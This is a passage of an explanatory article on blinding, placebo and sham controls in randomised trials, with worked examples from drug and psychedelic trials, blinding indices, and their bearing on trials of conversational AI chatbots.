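# Blinding and placebo controls in randomised trials of conversational AI

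## What blinding and placebo arms are for

Blinding in clinical trials keeps participants, and often the staff around them, unaware of which treatment each participant receives. A placebo is an imitation treatment, such as a capsule without the drug, that makes blinding possible. Both methods developed alongside trials of medicines. Researchers who test conversational AI now face the same problem that led drug researchers to adopt them.

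Suppose a team recruits 400 people with low mood and gives each of them one of two versions of the same chatbot. One version remembers earlier conversations and the other starts afresh each time. After a month, the people whose chatbot has memory report feeling better than the rest. Memory may have made the chatbot more helpful, but these people could also see that it remembered them, and some will have concluded that they had the better version. Expecting to improve may have made them feel better, or may only have led them to give more favourable answers on the questionnaire. The team can't tell from the difference between the groups alone which of these effects produced it.

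Chatbots may be especially prone to this. According to *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, 2026), a plan for a review of such trials, the large language models (LLMs) behind current chatbots adapt to the user and seem empathic, which can raise both engagement and expectancy (what a participant believes the treatment will do). The comparison group often gets something much duller, such as a little educational material.

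### Randomisation and its limits

In a randomised trial, chance decides which group, or arm, each participant joins, so nobody can choose or predict the assignment. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a widely used guideline for reporting trials, the main benefit is that this removes selection bias. The two arms of the chatbot trial will contain similar numbers of severely depressed people, technology enthusiasts and people who were about to recover anyway. Even traits that nobody thought to measure will be roughly balanced. Some imbalance will remain by chance, and researchers can use probability theory to estimate how large it is likely to be.

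Randomisation makes the arms comparable at the moment of assignment, but they can later come to differ for reasons unrelated to what the treatment does. Participants who know they have the new treatment may follow the instructions more faithfully, while those who know they have the old one may lose interest or look for help elsewhere. Blinding keeps participants from knowing which arm they are in, so that this knowledge can't affect their behaviour.

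### A blinded pill trial, step by step

In a hypothetical trial of a new anxiety capsule with 200 participants, the manufacturer makes two capsules that have the same colour, shape, size, smell and taste and differ only in the drug. Small mismatches matter, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* singles out differences in colour and taste as a particular problem.

Next, a statistician who has no contact with participants generates the sequence of assignments by computer. A pharmacy fills 200 identical, numbered bottles in the order of that list. The list then goes into locked storage or a central computer, ideally where even the statistician cannot access it.

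A doctor now enrols the participants. She checks each one's eligibility and obtains consent before taking the next bottle from the shelf. She cannot know what it contains. Trialists call this allocation concealment. If she could find out, she might delay enrolling a very anxious patient until a bottle with the drug came up, and the arms would differ before anyone had taken a capsule. Allocation concealment protects the sequence until assignment, and blinding applies afterwards. The difference matters for chatbots because researchers can always conceal the allocation, even when they cannot blind participants. A participant may recognise a chatbot variant from its second message even if a server assigned it secretly.

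During treatment the code stays sealed except in an emergency, such as when a participant falls seriously ill and a doctor may need to know what they have been taking. In the two ELEVATE UC trials of etrasimod, a drug for ulcerative colitis, investigators broke the code for four participants. Each bottle should have its own code, because if every drug bottle were labelled A and every placebo bottle B, breaking the code for one participant could reveal what everyone else was taking.

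At the end, an interviewer rates each participant's anxiety without knowing which arm the participant was in. An analyst then works on data in which the arms have neutral labels, and the team decides which participants and time points to count before anyone learns which label stands for which arm.

### Who can be blinded, and against what

The trial above blinds several different people, and each of them could distort the result in a different way.

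| Who is unaware of the arm | What may go wrong if this person knows |
|---|---|
| Participant | Reports the symptoms that seem expected; follows the treatment more or less faithfully; seeks extra care elsewhere; drops out |
| Care provider | Gives one arm more attention, encouragement or additional treatment |
| Data collector | Repeats surprising measurements, or urges one arm on during a test |
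| Outcome assessor | Reads doubtful signs in favour of the new treatment |
| Data analyst | Chooses flattering outcomes or time points; removes inconvenient participants |

Performance bias occurs when knowledge of the assigned arm changes behaviour or care, and detection bias occurs when it changes how someone measures the outcome. A trial can guard against one without the other. For example, surgeons know which operation they performed, but an outside observer can judge photographs of the wound without knowing which one it was.

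Blinding the outcome assessors is a weaker fallback in a chatbot trial. The usual outcomes are mood, loneliness or satisfaction, and participants rate these themselves, so they are also the assessors. Blinding the analyst is easy and worth doing, but it cannot remove bias from questionnaires that participants filled in knowing which arm they were in.

The label "double-blind" obscures most of these distinctions. About 40% of randomised trials in leading medical journals carry it, according to *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (2026), a survey nested in two fertility trials. Readers tend to assume that it means participants and doctors were blinded. When researchers asked investigators from 200 "double-blind" trials whom they had blinded, they got 18 different combinations, and about one trial in five had left participants, care providers or data collectors unblinded.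 *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which reports that survey, therefore recommends that authors name each group that was blinded.

### Placebo response and placebo effect

People in placebo arms often improve a good deal, and much of that improvement can have causes other than belief in the treatment. One cause is regression to the mean. People who enter a trial because of an unusually bad score tend to score better the next time, since the first score was partly due to a bad day.

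Tanboga (2026), in *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine*, gives an example using a scale with a population average of 50. Lasting differences between people contribute a variance of 100, and fluctuation between measurements contributes 64. Only 100/164 of any excess over the average is expected to persist, so a person who scores 70 at entry has an expected second score of 50 + (100/164) × 20, or about 62, without any treatment.

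A hypothetical three-arm trial admits only people with a score of 70. The first row of the table uses Tanboga's figure, and the figures in the other two rows are invented.

| Arm | Score at entry | Score at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Placebo | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Drug | 70 | 51 | 19 |

The placebo response is the whole 14-point change in the placebo arm. The untreated arm changed by eight points too, so any placebo effect would be in the remaining six. A placebo effect is the part of the response that comes from expectancy, conditioning (a learned association, such as that between taking pills and relief) and similar psychological processes. Because untreated participants know they received nothing, the six-point gap also reflects the attention the placebo group received, any extra care the untreated group sought, and politeness on the questionnaire.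 The drug itself adds five points (19 minus 14).

A trial with only the drug and placebo arms would measure those five points correctly, but it couldn't show how much of the 14 was psychological. Tanboga warns against reading a large improvement in a control arm as a large placebo effect. Likewise, if people who talk to a deliberately plain comparison chatbot feel better after a month, belief may explain little of the improvement.

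A placebo arm leaves expectancy in place but spreads it over both arms, so its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one arm's results from the other's. (Tanboga cautions that expectation and physiology may interact, so nobody can subtract a fixed "placebo share" from each patient's improvement.) In the trial of the remembering chatbot, the hopeful belief is mostly in one arm, so its effect remains in the result after the subtraction.

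### How much blinding matters on average

The best way to measure the effect of blinding is to randomise it. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, searched for trials that had in effect done this by making matching comparisons in blinded and unblinded patients. They found twelve, with 3,869 patients. Two had four arms: blinded treatment, blinded control, unblinded treatment and unblinded control. The other ten had three: real acupuncture, fake acupuncture and no acupuncture. Patients in these ten trials weren't told that some of the acupuncture was fake, so they knew whether they were getting acupuncture but not whether it was real.

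When patients rated their own symptoms, the unblinded comparisons made the treatment look better by 0.56 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71). An effect of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium-sized, so a bias this large would more than double it. The bias ranged from 0.12 to 1.06 across the trials. Unblinded control patients also dropped out more often than blinded ones (7% against 4%). In the two trials that recorded use of additional treatment, they were about one and a half times as likely to seek it, though this estimate is imprecise. Hróbjartsson and colleagues thought these differences were too modest to explain the result and attributed most of it to biased reporting and the placebo effect. In one acupuncture trial, blinded observers also timed how fast patients with arthritis could stand up and walk, and blinding the patients made almost no difference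 to those times.

In the three-arm trials, the unblinded comparison is between real acupuncture and no acupuncture, and the blinded one is between real and fake acupuncture. Subtracting the blinded effect from the unblinded one gives the effect of fake acupuncture compared with none, which is the six-point gap in the example above. Part of what the review counts as bias is thus a genuine improvement that patients felt, and a researcher interested in the whole package of care might want to keep it in the estimated effect.

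Six years later, a much larger study, known as MetaBLIND, produced contrary results. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) examined 142 meta-analyses from the Cochrane collection of medical reviews, covering 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis pooled blinded and unblinded trials of one medical question, and the team compared the two kinds within each question. They expressed the result as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that unblinded trials estimated a larger treatment benefit.

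Moustgaard and colleagues found no evidence of an average difference in any comparison, and wrote that this surprised them. The ratio was 0.91 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 1.34) for patients who reported their own outcomes, 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for assessors who judged subjective outcomes, and 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13) for trials with and without the label "double-blind".

The MetaBLIND researchers offered several explanations for their result besides the obvious one, that blinding matters less than people think. MetaBLIND compared different trials with one another, and blinded trials may differ from unblinded ones in other ways. For instance, unblinded trials may more often take place in ordinary practice, where patients follow treatment less strictly and benefit less, which would mask any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. The participants may also differ. *Results from a blind and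 a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* (2012) raised that possibility after a comparison of two hormone therapy trials in Estonia. Some trials that count as blinded will also have lost their blinding, for example because side effects revealed the drug. And MetaBLIND could only use questions for which both kinds of trial existed, which leaves out fields where everyone considers blinding indispensable.

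The estimate for self-reported outcomes, which matters most for chatbots, is also uncertain. It comes from 132 trials, only 33 of which had blinded patients. When the team excluded the trials whose blinding status was unclear, the ratio moved from 0.91 to 1.10, crossing 1, the value that indicates no difference.

The two studies disagree less when they are put on the same scale. By the usual conversion, MetaBLIND's 0.91 equals an exaggeration of about 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an understatement of 0.16. The ten acupuncture trials in the 2014 review averaged an exaggeration of 0.63, far outside that range. The review's other two trials, of the herbal remedy echinacea and of distant healing, averaged 0.17, which is within it. The disagreement may therefore have as much to do with acupuncture as with method. Acupuncture patients meet repeatedly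 with a practitioner who knows which treatment is real, and the ritual encourages high hopes. The echinacea and healing trials involved little contact and probably little hope. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, but it remains a conjecture because only two trials tested something other than acupuncture, and they also differed in design. If it is right, lack of blinding may bias trials of a chatbot that someone confides in every evening more as it does acupuncture trials than echinacea trials.

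Later reviews have moved back towards the traditional view, but they add less new evidence than they appear to. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined 47 studies. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found a ratio of 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) where patients were unblinded, a modest exaggeration that they rated as low-certainty evidence. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies and reported a much larger exaggeration for patient-reported outcomes, with a ratio of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48). This is almost certainly the 2014 result from twelve trials in another unit, because that result, 0.56 standard deviations, and its interval convert to exactly these three numbers. It should not count as a second confirmation. Wang, Parpia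 and colleagues also found a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes judged by unblinded assessors, which they rated as high-certainty evidence.

Knowing which arm a participant is in can also affect reports of harm. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared drug trials with and without blinded participants and found a ratio of 0.68, with the drugs appearing safer in the unblinded trials. A chatbot trial that relies on participants' reports of dependence or distress could likewise underestimate these harms.

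An average over all of medicine is a poor guide to a single trial. Pitre and colleagues expect the bias to depend on how strongly patients and staff already believe in the treatment, whether other effective help is available, and how subjective the outcome is. The trial of the remembering chatbot is at risk of bias on all three. Many participants arrive with opinions about AI, anyone disappointed with the forgetful version can open a different chatbot on the same phone, and participants rate their own mood.

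## How blinding fails in drug trials and how failure is measured

Matching capsules and a sealed code hide a treatment only until it starts to act. A drug that dries the mouth or alters perception gives participants evidence about which arm they are in, and a capsule that has no effect can do the same. Trialists call it functional unblinding when participants work out their arm from the treatment's perceptible effects. Participants in the treatment arm then tend to have higher hopes than those in the control arm, as in an open trial, so the effects of those hopes no longer cancel out when the arms are compared.

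### How participants find out

Participants can sometimes identify a drug by its taste. Blinding failed in a study of zinc for the common cold because zinc has a distinctive taste and aftertaste, according to *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments*. More often, participants guess from side effects. They have usually read a list of possible side effects before agreeing to take part, so they know that a dry mouth or nausea may mean they are taking the drug. *Participant's treatment guesses and adverse events in back pain trials* compared 45 trials and found that those with larger differences in adverse events between arms also tended to have larger differences in participants' guesses about their treatment. The correlation was modest (0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.55), and the influence may run both ways, because people who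 believe they are taking a drug may notice and report more symptoms.

Feeling nothing can also suggest to participants that they received the placebo, particularly when the real drug has a reputation for powerful effects. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* (2026) tried to weaken this clue in a trial of psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. The researchers told participants that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and niacin, although the study used only psilocybin and placebo. Someone who felt nothing could then suppose that they had taken ibuprofen.

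A striking benefit can also reveal which arm a participant is in. A person whose ten-year cough stops will probably conclude that the capsules contained the drug. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, a paper on cough medicines, points out that such unblinding need not invalidate a trial, because the participant has correctly noticed that the treatment works.

People who have taken a drug before can compare the new experience with their memory of it. *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception* (2026) shows how much this comparison can help them identify what they received. Each volunteer took a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms of LSD in different sessions. When asked at the end of each session what they had taken, the volunteers were right 54% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. When asked again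 at the end of the study, they were right 64% of the time. Recognition of the 20-microgram dose rose from 61% to 73%, but the volunteers did not clearly beat chance on the 10-microgram dose at either time.

Participants also talk to one another in waiting rooms and online patient groups. Feeling nothing after a dose is weak evidence of being on placebo, but it becomes much stronger when a participant hears that three others felt something within an hour. Researchers can ask participants not to discuss the trial, but they have little way to check whether participants comply.

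### Antidepressants and the dispute over side effects

The average advantage of antidepressants over placebo is small, so even a modest bias could account for much of it. Sceptics argue that patients notice side effects, realise they have the real drug and improve because they expect to.

One way to test the argument is to give the comparison group an active placebo, which imitates the treatment's side effects without its supposed active ingredient. Atropine, for example, dries the mouth much as the older antidepressants do. *Active placebos versus antidepressants for depression* (Moncrieff, Wessely and Hardy, 2004) pooled the trials that had used such placebos. Without one strongly positive outlier, the drugs' advantage was only 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.34). The reviewers concluded that unblinding may inflate the apparent efficacy of antidepressants in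 trials with inert placebos. This remains uncertain because the result depends on leaving out one trial, and the interval is wide enough to include the advantage of about 0.3 that trials of newer antidepressants have found with ordinary placebos.

Another test uses patients who had no side effects. If the drug's benefit comes from side effects revealing that patients are taking it, those without side effects should do no better than patients on placebo. In *Efficacy of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in the absence of side effects*, Hieronymus, Lisinski and Nilsson (2018) analysed individual patient records from 15 industry trials of citalopram and paroxetine. Both drugs are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a newer class of antidepressants. Patients without side effects still did clearly better than the placebo group, and among patients with early side effects, the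 severity of those effects did not predict the response. In a related analysis of SSRIs, Hieronymus and Nilsson found the same advantage over placebo, 0.29 standard deviations, whether or not patients reported adverse events.

This is good evidence that side effects are not the main source of the SSRIs' advantage, but it can't exclude a smaller contribution. Some patients in the "no side effects" group may have known what they were taking because they felt slightly different, even if they reported no adverse event. The comparison also loses some of the protection of randomisation, since chance did not decide who would tolerate the drug well.

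Few researchers have asked patients which treatment they think they received. *Assessment of blinding in randomized controlled trials of antidepressants for depressive disorders* (2022) found 154 double-blind trials from 2010 to 2020, of which 11 contained any information on whether the blinding had held. After adding older studies, the reviewers had usable data from nine studies. They measured the agreement between guesses and true assignments with kappa, which is 0 when guesses are no better than chance and 1 when they are all correct. Kappa was 0.21 for patients (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28) and 0.17 for assessors. If the trial arms were equal in size and guesses were evenly split between them, a kappa of 0.21 would mean that patients guessed correctly about 60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

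The reviewers found no significant link between the success of blinding and the size of the drug's effect, but nine studies are too few to rule one out. The correlation among patients was 0.37 (p = 0.32), in the direction sceptics would predict.

### What active placebos change

The most direct way to study active placebos is to give some participants an active placebo and others an ordinary one within the same trial. Neither group receives the drug under test, so if the active placebo group feels better, it is probably because its members believe they are being treated. Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* (2023) pooled 21 such trials from across medicine, with 1,462 participants. On outcomes that participants reported themselves, the active placebo group did better by 0.08 standard deviations (interval −0.04 to 0.20). In the five trials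 with a low risk of bias, the difference was 0.24 (0.13 to 0.34). Those five were not typical clinical trials, so the larger figure may not apply to patients.

*Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues, 2025) compared different trials of the same medical question, as MetaBLIND had done for blinding in general. On average, drugs looked almost equally effective whether the comparison group had an active or an ordinary placebo. The ratio of odds ratios was 0.98 (0.77 to 1.24), where a value below 1 would mean that ordinary placebos exaggerate the benefit. But the results varied a lot, and the prediction interval for a new medical question ran from 0.33 to 2.92, which allows for a large bias in either direction.

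An active placebo can also fail, either because it imitates the drug's side effects too weakly to maintain blinding or because it has a therapeutic or harmful effect of its own, which distorts the comparison. Cochrane advises particular care in choosing a placebo when the drug has pronounced side effects and participants report their own outcomes.

### MDMA and the US regulator

MDMA (ecstasy) gives patients very strong clues about whether they received the drug, unlike the faint clues from antidepressants. *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell, Ot'alora G. and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomised 104 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to talking therapy with either MDMA or a placebo. After 18 weeks, scores on a standard symptom scale had fallen by 23.7 points in the MDMA arm and 14.8 points in the placebo arm, a difference of 0.7 standard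 deviations. The assessors who rated the symptoms did not know which treatment each person had received.

At the end of the trial, the researchers asked participants which arm they thought they had been in, and most guessed correctly. In the MDMA arm, 49 of 52 people answered MDMA, one answered placebo and two could not tell. In the placebo arm, 33 of 44 answered placebo, nine answered MDMA and two could not tell. When asked why, 45 of the 52 people in the MDMA arm mentioned a positive mental or emotional effect, while 28 of the 44 in the placebo arm said they had felt no effect. Many could also draw on earlier experience, since 22 of the 53 people assigned to MDMA and 26 of the 51 assigned to placebo had taken the drug before. Guesses were about as accurate in the first large trial of the treatment, where 90% of all participants identified their arm, according to *Adapted Massed Exposure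 Therapy Enhanced with MDMA for PTSD (aMETEMP)*, the protocol for a later study.

Lykos Therapeutics, the company developing the treatment, used these two trials to apply for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In a briefing document for its advisory committee, the FDA (2024) called studies of MDMA "nearly impossible to blind". It described two possible sources of bias: people who recognised the drug may have improved because they expected to, and people who recognised the placebo may have done worse out of disappointment. Staff in the sessions could probably also tell from participants' behaviour what they had taken.

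The FDA considered the size of this bias unknowable and looked for other evidence that the drug worked. At a follow-up at least six months after treatment, the MDMA group was still doing better than the control group. But by then about a quarter of the participants had dropped out and some had used other treatments, and it was unclear how long the effects of unblinding might last.

The committee voted 9 to 2 against the treatment on efficacy and 10 to 1 against it on the balance of benefit and risk (Pharma Manufacturing, *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug*, 2024). The FDA rejected the application in August 2024 and released its rejection letter in September 2025. According to Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA's MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos*, the letter gave three reasons: the failure to record "positive" effects such as euphoria as adverse events, the lack of evidence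 that the benefit lasts, and selection bias. HCPLive (2025) traces the selection bias to the number of participants who had used MDMA before. Unblinding was not among the stated reasons, though accounts of the decision often cite it. Two of the three still bear on blinding, because people who have used MDMA before are well placed to recognise it, and records of euphoria would have shown how plainly each participant could feel the drug.

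According to Clinical Trials Arena, Lykos maintained that functional unblinding was very unlikely to explain the whole effect. Flameling, Aday and van Elk (2023) had already argued in *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* that the trial team's case for a minimal role of expectancy was unconvincing. The trial itself can't show whether unblinding explains the whole effect. A bias as large as the 0.56 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured, mainly in acupuncture patients, would account for most of the 0.7 difference, but nobody knows whether a similar bias occurs when a blinded assessor interviews people with PTSD.

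*Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (2025) points out that, even with unblinding, randomisation still guarantees that assignment to MDMA caused the average difference between the arms. How it did so remains unclear. If the drug raised people's hopes and the hopes reduced their symptoms, the benefit was real for those participants, but it may fade, or fail to appear in patients who have heard less enthusiastic things about MDMA.

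### Psychedelic trials since then, and disappointment

Later trials of related drugs have had the same difficulty, even with an active placebo. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (2026) compared psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush. A year after treatment, 16 of 17 people in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group named their treatment correctly. Their average confidence was at least 9 out of 10. Eight days after treatment, the rater, who was meant to be blinded, correctly classified 12 of the 17 people on psilocybin and 15 of the 17 on niacin.

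Many teams never measure how badly their blinding failed. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* (2026) cites a review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which had assessed blinding. Others start measuring too late. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* (2026) added its questions about treatment belief partway through the trial, so it has answers from only some participants.

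Disappointment in the placebo arm can make a treatment look more effective than it is. People who volunteer for a psychedelic trial often hope to get the drug. When they feel nothing after an hour, they realise they got the placebo, and they may feel worse, answer questions more negatively or leave the trial. In the trial by Mitchell and colleagues, eight people left the placebo arm early, compared with one in the MDMA arm. Disappointment could explain this difference, although two people in the placebo arm stopped treatment because of adverse events.

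Other fields offer some indirect evidence of disappointment. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* looked at whether poor blinding improves results in the treatment arm or worsens them in the placebo arm. It found no evidence of improvement in the treatment arm and reported a slight, inconclusive trend towards worse results in the placebo arm. Placebo groups did markedly worse in trials whose participants had prior experience of the treatment. People who know what the treatment feels like may be quicker to recognise its absence, though the study could not confirm that explanation.

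Participants in psychedelic trials correctly guess their treatment about 95% of the time, according to National Elf Service's *In the Land of the Unblind*, so the fair comparison is with antidepressant trials in which everyone knows what they are taking. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* reports that Williams and colleagues made this comparison and found no statistically significant difference in depression outcomes. Yet in placebo-controlled trials, psychedelics beat placebo by a much larger margin than antidepressants do. If people improve by similar amounts on both treatments, the larger margin must come from placebo groups that improve less in psychedelic trials, as we would expect if participants are disappointed when they realise they received placebo. The comparison is indirect, and the trials differ in their patients, treatment intensity and timing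 of outcome measurements. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two treatments work equally well.

### The James and Bang indices

The share of correct guesses is a crude measure. If 60% of a drug group guess correctly, they may have recognised the drug, or 60% of all participants may like to think they got it. A blinding index measures how far participants' guesses depart from random guessing. The two best-known indices, James and Bang, are named after the researchers who led their development.

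Bang's index describes one arm at a time:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

Bang's blinding index is 1 if everyone in the arm guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. In the trial by Mitchell and colleagues, it is (49 − 1)/52, or 0.92, for the MDMA arm and (33 − 9)/44, or 0.55, for the placebo arm. Roughly speaking, 92% of the MDMA arm and 55% of the placebo arm identified their treatment beyond what chance would produce.

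The two values need to be read together. The table compares the MDMA trial with an acupuncture trial by Lee and colleagues and an invented trial in which participants guess at random. The acupuncture trial's counts appear in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

| Trial | Arm | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial | Drug | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
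| | Placebo | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| MDMA | MDMA | 49 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| | Placebo | 33 | 9 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Acupuncture | Real | 33 | 11 | – | 0.50 |
| | Sham | 9 | 36 | – | −0.60 |

Values near 0 in both arms suggest random guessing. Clearly positive values in both arms, as in the MDMA trial, mean that people tended to know what they were getting. In the acupuncture trial, the value is positive in one arm and negative in the other because about three-quarters of the patients in both arms believed they had real acupuncture. Researchers call this pattern wishful thinking.

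*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* argues that blinding succeeded in the acupuncture trial, because the patients' guesses did not depend on the treatment they had received. A strict reading of Bang's index would count it as a failure, since neither arm, taken separately, appears to have guessed at random. The first reading is better for comparing the arms, because a mistaken belief cancels out if both arms share it. Adding the two arms' Bang values gives a quick check. The sum is −0.10 for the acupuncture trial, close to the ideal of 0, and 1.47 for the MDMA trial.

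James's index gives a single value for the whole trial. It builds on kappa and also gives credit for "don't know" answers, which it counts as successful blinding. With D as the share of "don't know" answers and kappa calculated from the remaining participants, its basic form is:

James index = [1 + D − (1 − D) × kappa] / 2

The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". Researchers commonly conclude that blinding failed when the whole confidence interval lies below 0.5. In the MDMA trial, four of 96 people answered "don't know", so D is 0.04. Kappa among the other 92 is 0.78, which gives an index of 0.15. The index for the acupuncture trial is 0.52.

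The James index's credit for "don't know" answers can mislead, because some participants say "don't know" out of caution or politeness when they have a definite suspicion. Suppose that in each arm of a trial two-thirds of participants say they don't know and the rest all guess correctly. The James index is then 0.67, well on the blinded side of 0.5. Bang's index would be 0.33 in each arm, which at least suggests a problem.

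One weakness of Bang's index is that its value depends on whether researchers include "don't know" answers in the denominator. Tanboga found a heart trial in which 11 patients guessed correctly, two guessed wrongly and 17 were uncertain. The index is 0.30 if all 30 count and 0.69 if only the 13 who guessed do, and the published table and its footnote appear to follow different conventions. The usual confidence interval is also unreliable when the index is at its extremes. For the 16 people who all recognised niacin, it would run from 1 to 1, wrongly implying that a result from such a small group has no uncertainty.

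There is also no agreed cut-off for successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, counts values up to 0.30 as successful blinding. If researchers publish the raw counts for each arm, readers can apply whichever convention they prefer.

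### Why a correct guess is hard to interpret

Both indices measure how often people guess the assigned treatment correctly, but not why. People who feel better tend to infer that they got the real treatment, so an effective treatment can unblind them even if it has no side effects.

Participants can guess their treatment more accurately than chance even if the drug has no perceptible effect except relief from the illness. In a hypothetical trial of such a drug, with 100 people in each arm, participants guess "drug" if they have improved and "placebo" if they have not. The drug works, so 60 people improve in the drug arm and 40 in the placebo arm. The 60 who improve on the drug and the 60 who do not improve on placebo guess correctly. Bang's index is 0.20 in both arms and kappa is 0.20 for the whole trial, almost the same as the 0.21 that reviewers found among antidepressant patients. Guesses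 of that accuracy may mean that side effects revealed the treatment, or only that the drug helped some people.

Now suppose that the drug is useless and 40 people improve in each arm. Half of all guesses are correct, as chance would predict. But a researcher who looks only at those who guessed correctly will find 40 people on the drug, all of whom improved, and 60 on placebo, none of whom did. The drug appears to work perfectly because participants guessed "drug" if they improved and "placebo" if they didn't, so selecting the correct guesses leaves out everyone on the drug who didn't improve and everyone on placebo who did.

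Something similar may have happened in a trial of spinal manipulation for pain, which *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (2026) reanalysed. Among participants who guessed wrongly or were unsure, average pain after four weeks was 19.5 points with real manipulation and 22.5 with the placebo version, a difference of three points. Among those who guessed correctly, the averages were 15.5 and 42.4, a difference of 27. The larger difference comes mostly from 14 people in the placebo group who were still in considerable pain. They may have guessed "placebo" because they were still in pain, but the data also fit the explanation that manipulation works only for people who know they are getting it.

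Clinicians' guesses raise the same problem. *Comparative efficacy of placebos in short-term antidepressant trials for major depression* describes a reanalysis of a trial that compared the antidepressant sertraline and the herbal remedy hypericum (St John's wort) with placebo. Patients whose clinicians guessed they were on an active treatment had more side effects, which suggests that side effects revealed who was on one. The active treatments also showed a larger advantage over placebo when clinicians guessed "active". Those clinicians may have rated their patients too generously, or they may have guessed "active" because they saw their patients recover.

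Sometimes the figures favour one explanation. In the MDMA trial, 29 of the 42 people assessed in the placebo arm improved by what the researchers considered a clinically meaningful amount, presumably because the therapy sessions helped. If participants had judged by improvement, most of this group would have guessed MDMA, but only nine of 44 did. Their guesses must have been based largely on something else, and the reasons they gave indicate that it was the lack of any felt effect during the sessions.

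### When to ask, and what CONSORT requires

The timing of a guess can help separate these explanations. Many antidepressants cause nausea within days but take weeks to lift mood, so a correct guess in the first week probably reflects side effects, while one in the eighth week could reflect side effects or improved mood. Tanboga recommends asking participants to guess before the treatment could plausibly have worked, and again later if useful. In a trial of a chatbot with memory, the first time to ask would be soon after the second conversation, when participants have had a chance to notice the memory but their mood has had little time to change.

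Researchers disagree about whether to let participants answer "don't know" or make them guess which treatment they received. They can do both by first asking whether participants are unsure and then asking for their best guess. Tanboga also suggests recording how confident participants are in their answer and their reasons for it, and the MDMA researchers did record reasons. A separate question about expectancy is useful because participants may be certain they received the drug and still doubt that it will help, so expectancy can differ between two arms with identical guesses.

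Researchers cannot correct a trial's result for failed blinding, even if they ask carefully which treatment people think was given. Excluding those who guessed correctly, or adjusting the statistics for guesses, can introduce new bias because the outcome may have influenced the guess.

Because of this difficulty, the CONSORT guideline for reporting trials no longer encourages authors to report how well blinding worked. The request appeared in the 2001 edition, was dropped in 2010 and is still absent from the 2025 checklist. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that participants and care providers often know by the end of a trial whether the treatment seems to have helped, so their guesses about who received which treatment may reflect a sound judgement of its efficacy rather than a failure of blinding. Researchers who ask for these guesses anyway should report all the answers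 and these limitations.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* urges authors to describe any known breaches of blinding and any steps they took to assess the risk of unblinding. It notes that only 8% of 300 publications on blinded trials had reported on that risk. It also suggests testing the blinding before the main trial begins. A team could give the drug and the placebo to a few volunteers and ask them to tell the two apart, while the placebo can still be improved.

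## Placebos for surgery, talking therapies and apps

A placebo capsule leaves out the drug and keeps everything else. An operation, psychotherapy or an app has no single ingredient to remove, so researchers must first decide which part of the experience they want to test, and then build a control that keeps the rest. When the control imitates a procedure, a device or an app, they usually call it a sham.

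### A sham heart procedure

Before 1960, some surgeons treated angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, by tying off an artery in the chest. Their patients reported relief. In two small blinded trials that followed, patients improved, but tying off the artery added no persuasive benefit, as Tanboga recounts.

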